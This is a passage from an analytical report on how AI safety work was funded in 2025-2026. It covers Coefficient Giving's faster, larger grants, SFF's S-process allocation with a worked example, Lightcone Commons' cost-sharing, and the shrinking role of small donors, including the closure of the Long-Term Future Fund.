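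The restrictions have since loosened. In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants. It would also consider, case by case, a few smaller areas such as research on humanity's long-term future. He did not think this changed much in practice, because Open Philanthropy could by then send such work to other donors. He did not mention insects or wild animals.

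### From $168 million to over $1 billion

Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

As the growth began, in March 2025, Berger wrote that spending on technical safety research, about $50 million in 2024, had been "too slow" and that "we're now playing catchup". Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior people, and a search for an outside expert to run the programme had failed. It had also been disappointed by its past technical grants and slow to notice that better AI models were making the research more useful. It had recognised early that information security, such as protecting AI models from theft, was important, but for several years nobody on the staff had clear responsibility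 for it.

The funder had already opened a call for technical research proposals, with at least $40 million to give. Its spending on technical research more than tripled in 2025, spread across more than 200 grants. The team changed its approval process for the call to speed up decisions.

Oehlsen explained why Coefficient Giving was going further when she announced its 2026 figures. Like many experts, she now expects transformative AI sooner than she did before, possibly within a few years. She pointed to rapid progress in AI's abilities, the spread of coding agents, the AI companies' revenue and her own daily use of the models. If time is short, work that starts in 2028 may come too late. She added that most of the grants would be worth making even if progress took longer.

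Her other reason was that a wave of new donors may be coming. An organisation needs time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to it than the same amount in two years. Groups that grow now should be able to use the new donors' money well. Oehlsen admitted that nobody knows how much will come or when. If it comes late, Coefficient may have to keep paying by itself for the large budgets it helped create.

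### Faster decisions and larger grants

A typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the lead investigator, instead of the usual two rounds of approval by senior staff. Coefficient has also shortened investigations and removed steps for grants clearly above its bar. Staff have begun using AI tools for write-ups and cost-effectiveness estimates.

The fastest approval Coefficient has cited took 12 days. The grant was for a mathematics institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, is founding to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient called the $10 million an initial grant, so more may follow.

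Grants have grown as well. Coefficient's main AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025, averaging $1.7 million. By mid-October it listed 75 for 2026, averaging $3.2 million, and that list leaves out some of the largest. Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI together received about $300 million, nearly a third of the $1 billion expected for the year. Coefficient has also encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more, especially for computing power and salaries that can compete with those at the AI companies.

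Resolution's $160 million is the largest of these grants. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, started the nonprofit in June 2026 with colleagues from the institute and from Timaeus, an alignment research group. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental research on alignment. Its aim is to find out with more confidence whether a powerful AI system will behave as intended. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) put the grant at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit.

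Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. Coefficient confirmed the award six weeks after the first conversation. It is Resolution's only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to raise money from others once it has shown results.

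On 9 September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a public search for more people like Irving. It invites founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations and lists some that Coefficient wants to exist. *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and argues that AI needs similar institutions. Funding runs from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for a large organisation. Coefficient also pays a bounty for referrals of successful founders, uses talent scouts and holds pitch days with partners. The call has no deadline, but Coefficient may close it if too many people apply.

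### Speed and scrutiny

The harm from slow decisions is easy to overlook, because nobody sees the research that didn't happen. Tuna regrets a similar delay outside AI. Open Philanthropy identified lead poisoning as a promising cause in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it waited for more data.

Still, Berger blamed the slow spending on technical safety in 2024 on unfilled jobs and low expectations of the research, not on long investigations. Removing sign-offs helps with the shortage of people, since each grantmaker can handle more grants. But it would not have corrected a mistaken view of the whole field, which requires someone to notice that the view is out of date.

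Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on what it can do. Muehlhauser estimated in spring 2026 that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that if Coefficient hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

The writer Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for SFF, found this hard to believe. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. SFF's part-time evaluators spend a month or two on a round and move millions of dollars to groups like these. He asked why Coefficient can't do the same if that works.

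Muehlhauser answered that a good group may have a funding gap for several reasons. The group may be seeking other funders on purpose, or the work that more money would pay for may do some good but fall below Coefficient's bar. Coefficient may also have funded the group recently and not have time to review it again, or the group may be in its queue. Muehlhauser expected many of the new staff to work on strategy and on finding founders, which SFF's evaluators rarely do.

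His answer partly concedes the point. A quick, shallow review could clear a queue of good groups waiting for their grants to be renewed, and the simpler approvals Coefficient has since introduced should help. They cannot help as much with creating new organisations, because most of that time goes into finding the right person.

Hiring has been difficult too. Coefficient aimed to add about 70 people in 2026 across all its causes, but in May it extended the deadline for its AI jobs because too few people had applied. Its own standards may explain some of the shortage. Muehlhauser said that generalist roles could suit recent graduates and named four such hires, and a commenter noted that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Oehlsen wrote that Coefficient was "hiring aggressively", but a month later, in mid-October, its careers page listed no open roles.

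More scrutiny does not always lead to better choices. In 2019 Coefficient made its first grant, of $250,000, to what became the training programme MATS. MATS was then a student side project with no permanent full-time staff, so a long investigation would have had little to examine. Berger chose this example because it turned out well, and similar bets that failed get less attention. The older process did not prevent Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which another commenter on Muehlhauser's post cited as a reason for more care.

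The faster process is easiest to justify for renewals, because Coefficient already knows the groups, and for small grants, because a failed one wastes little money. It is harder to justify for very large grants to new organisations. Coefficient's guidance allows four to six months for a complex or multi-year commitment, but Resolution's took six weeks. Irving's record and the $52 million held back reduce the risk, but no other funder has checked the plan by putting in its own money. Saving staff time is also a weak reason for haste, since another month of one investigator's work would cost a tiny fraction of $160 million. The case for deciding in six weeks therefore depends almost entirely on how soon transformative AI will arrive.

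## How funds with several evaluators divide the money

Scott Alexander compared Coefficient with SFF, which works very differently, when he asked why Coefficient could not clear its queue faster. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) organises SFF's rounds, and about a dozen outsiders judge the applications part-time. Each of them states how much good more money would do at each applicant, and software turns the answers into grants. The evaluators don't vote, and they don't have to agree. SFF calls this the S-process, and Oliver Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, uses a version of it.

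### The steps of a round

Applicants fill in one form, which was due on 22 April in 2026. The evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, skim all the applications and rate their interest in each from 0 to 4. They then claim the ones they want to investigate, and each must form an opinion on at least 50. They can read one another's notes, ask questions and argue about cases in meetings.

Evaluators draw a curve for each applicant rather than propose a grant size. The curve shows how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding, which economists call marginal value. It normally slopes down, because a group's first $100,000 might pay its founder while its tenth $100,000 pays for something it could manage without. Where the curve reaches zero, the evaluator thinks more money would do no good.

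The funders then rate the evaluators in a similar way, and these ratings determine each evaluator's budget. For example, a funder who trusts one evaluator most can let her direct the first million dollars and divide the rest among her and two others.

Next, the software has the evaluators take turns until the money runs out. On each turn, it gives some of an evaluator's budget to the applicant whose next dollar is worth most on that evaluator's curves, given what the applicant has already received from everyone. The funders can review the result and the notes, then change their weights or totals. When SFF announced one earlier round, it said the final amounts came from numbers that both funders and evaluators had entered.

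### A worked example

Suppose a funder has $600,000 and lets two evaluators, Ana and Ben, direct half each. They have assessed a research lab, a training course and a policy group. The table shows how much good each evaluator thinks the first, second and third $100,000 would do at each organisation.

| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 8, 1 | 7, 3, 0 |
| Training course | 6, 4, 1 | 4, 2, 0 |
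| Policy group | 3, 1, 0 | 9, 6, 5 |

The software compares Ana's numbers only with Ana's other numbers, so an evaluator who marks everything generously gains no influence. If money moves in steps of $100,000 and Ana starts, the six turns go like this:

| Turn | Evaluator | Where the $100,000 goes | Value to that evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Lab | 10 |
| 2 | Ben | Policy group | 9 |
| 3 | Ana | Lab | 8 |
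| 4 | Ben | Policy group | 6 |
| 5 | Ana | Course | 6 |
| 6 | Ben | Policy group | 5 |

The lab gets $200,000, the course $100,000 and the policy group $300,000. The policy group gets half the money even though Ana rates it lowest. A committee that had to agree would probably have given it less. The main attraction of the S-process is that one enthusiastic evaluator can get an unusual project funded without majority support.

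Taking turns also avoids some waste. If Ana and Ben had each spent $300,000 without knowing about the other, Ana would have given the lab $200,000 and Ben another $100,000. Neither thinks the lab's third $100,000 would do much good.

Now suppose the funder reads the notes, finds Ana more convincing and raises her budget to $400,000, leaving Ben $200,000. If Ana takes two turns for each of Ben's, all three applicants end up with $200,000. The policy group gets $100,000 less, although nobody changed their mind about it. Real applicants face the same uncertainty, because the funders set the total and the evaluators' budgets only at the end.

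Evaluators can game the method. With equal budgets, Ana could pretend that the lab's first and second $100,000 were worth only 3 each. She would then spend her first two turns on the course. Ben, seeing the lab unfunded, would pay for its first $100,000, and Ana would pay for the second. The lab would still get $200,000, but the course would get $100,000 more and the policy group $100,000 less, which Ana prefers. The system therefore depends on evaluators being honest, and on colleagues who can see their notes and ask why they gave such a low curve to a lab they praise.

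### Speculation Grants

SFF gives about 40 people, called Speculators, budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to approve grants outside the main timetable, so that a project that needs money in May doesn't have to wait until September for a decision. Manifund puts their combined budget at about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme started. Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May 2026.

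A Speculation Grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the next main round. Over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one. An application without one is considered only if an evaluator brings it in and evaluates it personally.

### The 2026 results

SFF expected its main round to distribute $14–28 million. It recommended $63.13 million, in 115 grants to 114 organisations.

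| Source of the recommendation | Evaluators | Expected, $ million | Recommended, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 3 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 3 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender" | – | – | 10.40 |
| **Total** | **12** | **14–28** | **63.13** |

The tracks are panels of evaluators whom SFF asks to look for particular values, and they share applicants. SFF promised in its call for applications that all three tracks would evaluate every application guaranteed a place. It gave the Main Track the largest budget because that track was meant to support many values together, including fairness and freedom.

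Instead, the three Freedom Track evaluators directed an average of about $10.4 million each, when the estimate implied around $1 million, and the six Main Track evaluators averaged $2.2 million. Since budgets depend on the funders' ratings, the funders must have valued the Freedom Track's further recommendations much more than SFF had expected. Judging by its name, the Synthetic Mean Recommender is an artificial evaluator that averages the real evaluators' curves. If so, it would favour groups that many evaluators like moderately, which might otherwise lose out to one person's favourites.

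The average grant rose from about $390,000 in 2025 to $549,000 in 2026. Not all of the money is for AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified about 86% of that year's money as AI, and the same share of the 2026 round would be $54 million. SFF is also running three smaller rounds of $2–4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, but had not published their results by 1 November.

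An evaluator's support does not guarantee a grant, even after the software has calculated the allocations. SFF has revised its main results since publishing them on 30 September. Two weeks after publication, the total was about $1.4 million lower, and SFF warned that details could still change. In one public revision, on 3 October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, over public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a Speculation Grant. Ethan Ashkie, who runs SFC, had also acknowledged in September that SFC did not facilitate some of the grants that evaluators recommended.

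### An evaluator's complaints

In July 2026, before the funders had made their decisions, one of the six Main Track evaluators published *SFF is very suboptimal*. The post describes a slow process that exhausts both applicants and evaluators. SFF runs its main round only once a year and takes five months after the deadline to reach a decision. A group's plans can change in that time, and a new project may need a year's money in hand before anyone will leave a job to start it.

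SFF told evaluators that they would need only 30 hours, but the compulsory tasks alone took much longer. One task was to glance at and score 150–200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. The critic read no application in full, and evaluators often worked from AI summaries. Even if evaluators had spent all 30 hours on the 50 required opinions, they would have had 36 minutes for each. At 30 hours each, the twelve evaluators together would have directed about $175,000 for every hour they worked.

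The critic also thought that several evaluators had drawn curves that did not match their own views. One experienced evaluator's curves gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. The evaluator raised this limit for some applicants after the critic objected. An evaluator from the round commented that they might be this person and that the limit made more sense in context, but endorsed the whole post. In the example above, if Ben had mistakenly entered zero for the policy group's third $100,000, his last turn would have gone to the course, which he thinks would do less than half as much good with the money.

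Nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next, and most of the evaluators had never done the job before. They also lack the information about organisations that professional grantmakers collect. A Coefficient investigator renewing a grant can check what the group promised last time, while an SFF evaluator may be meeting the group for the first time.

SFC replied that evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but that the rest of the required work was the same and they divided the proposals among themselves. The bug that made the skimming task impossible to finish affected three proposals, and SFC fixed it within a day of hearing about it. SFC also found that the software had cut short or reversed four of the critic's notes, and it offered to help restore them. It argued that a shorter form would attract more careless applications,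 and it pointed to the Speculation Grants as the answer to slowness.

These corrections make the software look less bad than the post did, but the case for the present timetable is still weak. Speculation Grants help with small, urgent needs, but a group that wants $2 million has to wait. Memory is lost between rounds because each round has new part-time evaluators, so better software can only partly fix the problem. SFC's point about the form is stronger. A commenter used to American medical research grants, where applications can run past 100 pages, found SFF's form easy by comparison.

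Even the critic thought the decisions were "moderately good" and that SFF did more good than harm, as long as it was not crowding out something better. The critic estimated that SFF's grants probably achieve over half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. SFF did not publish a rebuttal of the claim that its rules to limit advocacy had wasted evaluators' time, and Ashkie later conceded that the round had caused confusion and delays.

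### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

Habryka designed Lightcone Commons partly to fix these problems. Each evaluator submits a "funding order", a list of where they would send each successive dollar if they were the only funder. Funders can write their own order, defer to evaluators or do both. When several funders want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to the total each is giving in that round.

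If three funders bring $10 million, $5 million and $1 million, and all want a project to get $320,000, each pays 2% of what they brought, because the grant is 2% of their combined $16 million. They pay $200,000, $100,000 and $20,000. If the smallest funder wants the project to get only $160,000, all three split the first $160,000 in proportion to what they brought, and the two larger funders split the rest the same way. The three then pay about $207,000, $103,000 and $10,000.

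The rule is meant to stop funders from waiting for one another. According to Lightcone Commons, investors like to invest early because they get more equity for their money, while donors like to give last. If someone else pays for the project everybody wants, a donor has more left for projects only they care about.

Splitting the cost reduces the temptation to hide interest in a project but doesn't remove it. If the $10 million funder hid their interest, the other two would pay about $267,000 and $53,000. A funder can also pay less by bringing less money to the round. If the same funder brought $4 million instead of $10 million, their share would fall from $200,000 to $128,000. Moskovitz planned to bring about $5 million to the first round and Tallinn offered $10 million, so Moskovitz would pay half as much as Tallinn on a shared project, although he gives far more to AI safety overall.

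The platform's main protection is that people can see what the others are doing. By default, all funders and evaluators can see the evaluators' funding orders. If one funder changes their allocation, the others can respond, but no funder can block another's grant. The round closes only when everyone has approved their own allocation. According to *Lightcone Commons*, funders then have two months to pay, and Habryka will permanently bar anyone who doesn't.

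Applicants answer four questions and can edit the answers later. They don't need a Speculation Grant to be considered on equal terms. Evaluators can stick to subjects they know, skip meetings and keep their priorities from one round to the next, so more should carry over between rounds than at SFF. They share a fee of 2% of the money they direct, and Lightcone charges another 3%. On $45 million, at full rates, the fifteen evaluators would earn $60,000 each on average. The fee pays for more careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for persuading funders, which is easier to measure than whether a grant did any good.

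A funder can give selected people a budget for making urgent grants directly. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that evaluators award the project in the next round goes back into that person's budget. The grantor can therefore act quickly, and will have less to give next time only if the evaluators award the project less than $10,000.

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August. Lightcone Commons expected the round to distribute about $45 million, and by mid-November it had announced that the grants were decided and posted a report. The prediction market company Manifold Markets had heard by 1 November, when it announced that the funders would give it $275,000. That was ten weeks after the deadline, about half the time SFF took. Habryka wants to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

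Grants may be harder to trace through Lightcone Commons than through SFF, which lists most of its recommendations. Under Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, each funder decides whether to publish their grants, though evaluators may publish their own orders and how much of each recommendation the round filled.

### Several evaluators, few donors

An organisation can fail to get money because a grantmaker misjudges it, or because the donor loses interest or becomes poorer. Using several evaluators mainly protects against misjudgement. A group that one Coefficient investigator finds unconvincing can still win over one of SFF's twelve evaluators. Tallinn's money has reached projects as varied as longevity research and campaigns to give rivers legal rights, which suggests that his evaluators have had real freedom.

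However, the evaluators are not fully independent of each other, so adding more of them won't correct any blind spot they share. At least two of Lightcone's fifteen, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, also evaluated for SFF in 2025. Soares and another Lightcone evaluator, Eliezer Yudkowsky, both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Habryka personally selects the evaluators unless a funder brings their own, and he is one himself. His staff also give every application a star rating before the evaluators see it.

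Adding evaluators does even less to protect the field from losing a donor. SFF's 2026 main round had twelve evaluators but only two funders. Tallinn's part of it was almost exactly the size of the whole 2025 round, so the growth came from Moskovitz. If he left, the evaluators' combined budget would fall by nearly half. Tallinn and Moskovitz are also the two largest named funders of Lightcone's first round, so a group that adds a Lightcone grant to one from SFF may gain no new donor.

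The two men's fortunes may also fall together. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that both are heavily exposed to the value of AI companies. If so, a crash could shrink SFF's round and Lightcone's at the same time. One person Chen consulted thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI progress had stalled. But organisations would still have salaries to pay, and AI could keep improving even if share prices fell.

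The donors also control how much variety they fund, because they read the recommendations before setting the evaluators' budgets and can withhold money from any evaluator whose choices they dislike. The critic of SFF counted this as a strength, because it keeps the giving responsive to the funders' views instead of handing power to a foundation. But an applicant the donors dislike can still end up with no grant, even when twelve evaluators have given independent opinions.

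Lightcone Commons could reduce the dependence on a few donors if it brings in new ones. Anyone with a real chance of giving $50,000 in a round can ask to join without committing anything in advance. Habryka estimates that funders need two or three hours to reach a decision if they bring an evaluator they trust, about ten if they have to choose among evaluators they don't know, and about 50 if they want to pick the projects themselves. For a busy person with a new fortune, that is much quicker than hiring a foundation's staff.

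## Small donors: how many there are and what they pay for

Many organised ways of giving to AI safety have minimums above Lightcone Commons' $50,000. According to Manifund, Longview's private funds are open to people giving over $100,000, Coefficient is recruiting donors who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview's advisers want clients who give at least $1 million a year. Small donors, meaning individuals who give less than about $10,000 a year, have to use a public fund or an online platform, or give directly to an organisation.

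The claim that small donors are growing could mean that more people give, that they give more in total, or that they supply a larger share of the field's money. No reliable field-wide figure exists for any of the three. The partial figures show rising totals at one public fund, a flat number of donors at one old institute, and a steep fall at the best-known fund for early-stage projects. Small donors' share has probably fallen, because the largest funders have grown much faster.

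### The Emerging Challenges Fund

Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) has the most useful data series. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income, set up the fund with Longview in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund. It wanted an option for donors who preferred larger, easily explained projects to the small and sometimes obscure ones that the Long-Term Future Fund supported (Townsend 2023, *Evaluation report*). Longview chose the grants, which covered AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons.

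| Year | Grants | Donors since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $175,000 | 295 by December |
| 2023 | $732,000 | 598 by August |
| 2024 | $1.29 million | no figure |
| 2025 | $1.5 million | probably 2,171 by November |

The early counts come from Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund December 2022 Grants Report* (2022) and, for August 2023, its *Longtermism Fund* (2023). Longview listed the 2023 and 2024 grants in a post on CEA's forum.

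The last count of donors to the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) is ambiguous. *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (Longview Philanthropy, 2025) refers to "the $1.5M contributed by 2,171 donors in 2025", which taken literally is about $690 each. But the closing notice, Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, gives "more than 2,000 donors" for the whole period since August 2022. If 2,171 people had given in 2025 alone, the total for the whole period should be noticeably higher, because some earlier donors must have stopped. The 2,171 is therefore probably everyone who had ever given, in which case the $690 average divides one year's money by more than three years' donors.

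On that reading, the fund gained about 38 new donors a month between December 2022 and August 2023, and about 58 a month after that. A running total can only go up, so it doesn't show how many people were still giving. Grants rose by 77% in 2024 and by about 16% in 2025. The $1.5 million was about 0.3% of Manifund's total for the field in 2025, and some of it went to work on pathogens and nuclear weapons.

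Not all of it came from small donors, either. Longview directed people to its private funds only if they were giving more than $100,000, so a few five-figure gifts could have made up much of the total.

Longview closed the fund to new donations in 2026, with a final grant round for money that arrived by 30 September. It said that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention, and that its own strength is advising major donors. It didn't cite a shortage of donors. The fund's size also helps explain the decision. Its $1.5 million was about 2% of what Longview directed in 2025, and fifteen people each giving the $100,000 minimum for a private fund would replace it.

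Longview pointed its donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which it said it had not evaluated in depth. In November 2023 that fund planned to split its money equally between the ECF and the Long-Term Future Fund, both of which have now closed.

### Donors who give to one organisation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the two groups that did nearly all AI safety work in 2014, has run public fundraisers on and off for more than a decade. Published donor counts for three of them can be compared.

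| Fundraiser | Donors | Amount given | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | 263 | $631,957 | $2,400 |
| December 2017 | 358 | $2,504,625 | $7,000 |
| December 2017, without Vitalik Buterin | 357 | $1,740,655 | $4,900 |
| December 2025 | about 350 | $1,802,437 | $5,150 |

Soares (2015) reported in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* that the 2015 drive was MIRI's biggest up to then. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) covers the 2017 drive, in which Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $763,970. The latest figures are from MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

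MIRI had about as many donors in 2025 as in 2017. Excluding Buterin, they gave almost the same total, before adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, funding for the field grew from about $9 million to more than $500 million, though the two figures are not strictly comparable.

One institute's results are weak evidence about a whole field, and there were reasons to expect MIRI's to be poor. It had not held a fundraiser for six years, its strategy had changed, and cryptocurrency prices, which matter to some of its donors, were down. The total was flat, but many of the donors changed. Only 155 of the 2025 donors had given before, so at least 200 of the people who gave in 2017 did not give in 2025. The 195 new donors provided 38% of the money. MIRI describes all its donors in this fundraiser as small, but about 50 of them gave roughly $5,000 or more, which raised the average.

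Other groups publish less. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) shows $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million but gives no donor count. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, raised $100,000 through Manifund, enough to fund it for more than a third of 2025. Neither figure separates small gifts from large ones, and a single year's total can't show a trend.

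Individual giving is growing fastest among richer people. Founders Pledge, whose members are mostly entrepreneurs, took in $10.8 million for work on catastrophic risks in 2025, 277% more than the year before, which implies about $2.9 million in 2024. Even Giving What We Can, which invites people on ordinary incomes to pledge, gets the largest part of its donations across all causes from people in the $10,000–100,000 bracket, according to *GWWC's 2025 Impact Evaluation Executive Summary*. Several of its donors now give $1 million or more.

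### Manifund's platform

Manifund is the easiest place for a small donor to pick a project. Applicants post their proposals publicly, and anyone can see who has already given and add money. Donors gave $5.9 million to 144 projects through the platform in 2025, and $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026.

Nearly all of the rise so far comes from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money, so the rise is weaker evidence that small giving is growing than it looks. The fund gave $1.75 million through its Manifund account in 2025 and $2.77 million in 2026 up to 1 November. Everyone else gave about $4.15 million in 2025 and $4.28 million in the first ten months of 2026. At that pace, their giving will rise by about a quarter over the full year.

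"Everyone else" includes the regrantors, people with a budget to spend on projects they choose. Many are AI safety researchers. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 22 of them, who have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. In the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, an average of about $13,700. The smallest were $50, and the largest was $200,000 from Neel Nanda to Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle superintelligent AI.

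The public gave little to the projects that regrantors funded most. The top eight in that cycle raised $1.24 million on Manifund, including $1.11 million from regrantors. Other donors gave about $124,000, of which $103,000 went to Lightcone Infrastructure. The public's share is probably higher for other projects on the platform, because these eight were selected by how much regrantors gave them. Even so, Manifund seems mostly to help well-informed people direct larger donors' money in small amounts.

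### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the obvious place for small donors to give to AI safety. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and it took donations from anyone and applications all year round. Its managers were part-time and mainly worked in research, policy or running organisations. They made over 820 grants worth about $35 million in total. The grants were typically $10,000 to $150,000 and often went to individuals without an institution.

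Through 2024 the fund gave $5–6 million a year, in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made 20 grants worth $1.16 million, a fall of about four-fifths. Its giving had recovered slightly by August 2026, when the managers announced that they were closing it. EA Funds, the part of CEA that hosts the fund, lists 18 grants worth $1.52 million for 2026.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons for the fund's closure. When the fund started, few others made grants in AI safety, but large programmes now pay for technical research, policy, field-building and career changes. The managers also had other work that seemed more useful to them, and one of them, Oliver Habryka, had just launched Lightcone Commons.

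Another reason was that the grants managers found most exciting often caused CEA the most legal and reputational trouble. These included payments to individuals and companies, and funding for work close to policy advocacy. They also took a disproportionate amount of time. The manager who wrote the announcement had begun choosing grants that CEA could comfortably handle, and called this a reasonable tradeoff for CEA but not one they wanted to make.

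The announcement also argues that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop good judgement about a field. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing research, so they find it hard to become confident in an overlooked or unfashionable idea. The author concedes that CEA works better with dedicated staff, particularly for processing large numbers of small grants.

These reasons don't include a lack of donations, and the fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed, more than three times what it gave in 2025. A shortage of money therefore probably didn't hold it back at the end, and the stated reasons suggest that the managers ran out of time and patience first. But the announcement doesn't explain the sudden drop in grants in 2025. It also doesn't report how much the fund was receiving or from whom, and some of the $5–6 million a year may have come from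 large donors, so the drop in grants doesn't show that small donors gave less.

The managers set aside about $2.8 million of the balance for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. This was awkward because Habryka helped run the fund and also runs the platform receiving the money. Lightcone waived its 5% fee on the contribution, which would have been about $100,000 on $2 million. A commenter approved but argued that the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, many of the people who get the money will be friends or former colleagues of the people awarding it.

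The other $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund, CEA's replacement for the LTFF. The old managers did not pass on the LTFF's name, because they thought its record belonged to the people who had run it and that the new team should earn its own. Lowe Lundin runs the new fund full-time, although the old managers distrusted full-time grantmakers. The fund takes applications at any time from individuals and new organisations and rarely gives more than $300,000. It aims to answer in six to eight weeks, but replies are taking longer, according to its application form.

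Small donors have little to judge the new fund by. It had published none of its grants nearly three months after its launch, though it has promised a first report before the end of 2026. It is asking for donations and needs them, since its seed money is less than a fifth of what the LTFF used to give in a year.

### The share of the field's money

The two public funds, the ECF and the LTFF, together gave about $6.8 million in 2024 and $2.7 million in 2025. Over the same period, the combined giving of Coefficient, SFF, Longview and the LTFF rose from about $245 million to $447 million, so the two funds' grants fell from nearly 3% of that sum to 0.6%.

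A more generous estimate for 2025 includes every channel with a published figure. The ECF gave $1.5 million and the LTFF $1.2 million. Manifund moved $4.2 million, excluding the Tactical Opportunities Fund. MIRI's donors gave $1.8 million and Lightcone Infrastructure's gave $1.5 million. That makes about $10 million, or 1.8% of Manifund's total for the field. The estimate counts regrantors' budgets and five-figure gifts as small donations, so small donors gave less than this through these channels. But it misses gifts made directly to groups that publish no figures. Those gifts would have to total several times the estimate for small donors to provide even a tenth of the field's funding.

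A proper test of growth would need the same organisations to report every year how many people gave less than $10,000 and how much they gave in total. MIRI and the now-closed ECF come closest to providing this.

### What a small gift can do

Small gifts can fund a person or an idea before any institution will. Holly Elmore was organising alone when individual donors gave her between about $400 and $10,000 each. She used the money to leave her job and then set up PauseAI US, according to *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. The donors belonged to Giving What We Can and did not need a tax deduction, so she could take their money before she had a charity. She also won a grant as an individual from Lightspeed Grants, an earlier funding programme.

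The sums can be tiny. Ryan Kidd, a Manifund regrantor, gave $900 for a student to present research at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and $500 for someone's emergency travel to another event. PauseAI (2025), which is separate from PauseAI US, asked its supporters for €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026. It argued that the money would let a volunteer lead a local chapter rather than just send a few emails.

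The speed of funding matters most when an organisation is about to run out of money. Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, warned that its funding would end in June 2025. That month four regrantors gave it $115,000, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo, and other donors on Manifund added $20,000.

But large donors' money now pays for many small, fast grants. BlueDot, which Coefficient supports, had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, nearly all of them that year. That is more than the LTFF made in nine years. BlueDot's "rapid grants" average about $3,000, and applicants spend about 15 minutes applying and usually wait five days. Grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, divided $1 million among 33 projects in its first round, all of it from one donor, Anton Makiievskyi. Newcomers therefore need small donors less than they did in 2017, as long as their ideas appeal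 to BlueDot or another regranter.

Small donors remain more important to groups that large funders avoid. Someone giving $500 doesn't have to persuade a committee and has much less reputation to protect. Elmore argued that PauseAI US, as a political organisation, could not apply for many common kinds of charitable funding. Lightcone Infrastructure, which lost most of its support from Open Philanthropy, has a similar problem. Two regrantors who gave to it, Lauren Mangla and Thomas Larsen, mentioned that it had trouble raising money from the usual funders.

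Besides any legal advantages, having many donors can be evidence of independence. When choosing ECF grants, Longview asked whether an organisation would benefit from showing that it didn't depend on a major funder or on industry. The best example is from 2024, when Longview gave $733,000, over half of that year's grants, to six European civil society organisations. The European Union had invited them to help draft the code of practice for its AI Act, and they needed money quickly from a source that nobody could easily call an interest group.

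The ECF's 2,000 donors are weaker evidence of public backing than MIRI's 350. A pooled fund can truthfully say that its money comes from many people, but only a gift made directly to a group shows that the donor supports it. The ECF's donors didn't choose those six organisations and may never have heard of them. Longview's staff chose them, and most of Longview's work is advising major donors.

Small gifts can also bring in larger ones, because some big donors offer to match them. SFF promised MIRI up to $1.6 million on these terms, and the public gave enough in December 2025 to claim all of it. Employers' matching schemes added over $62,000 during MIRI's 2018 fundraiser (Ó Riain, 2019, *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*). How much extra money a match brings in depends on what the matching donor would have done otherwise.

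### What small gifts cost to raise

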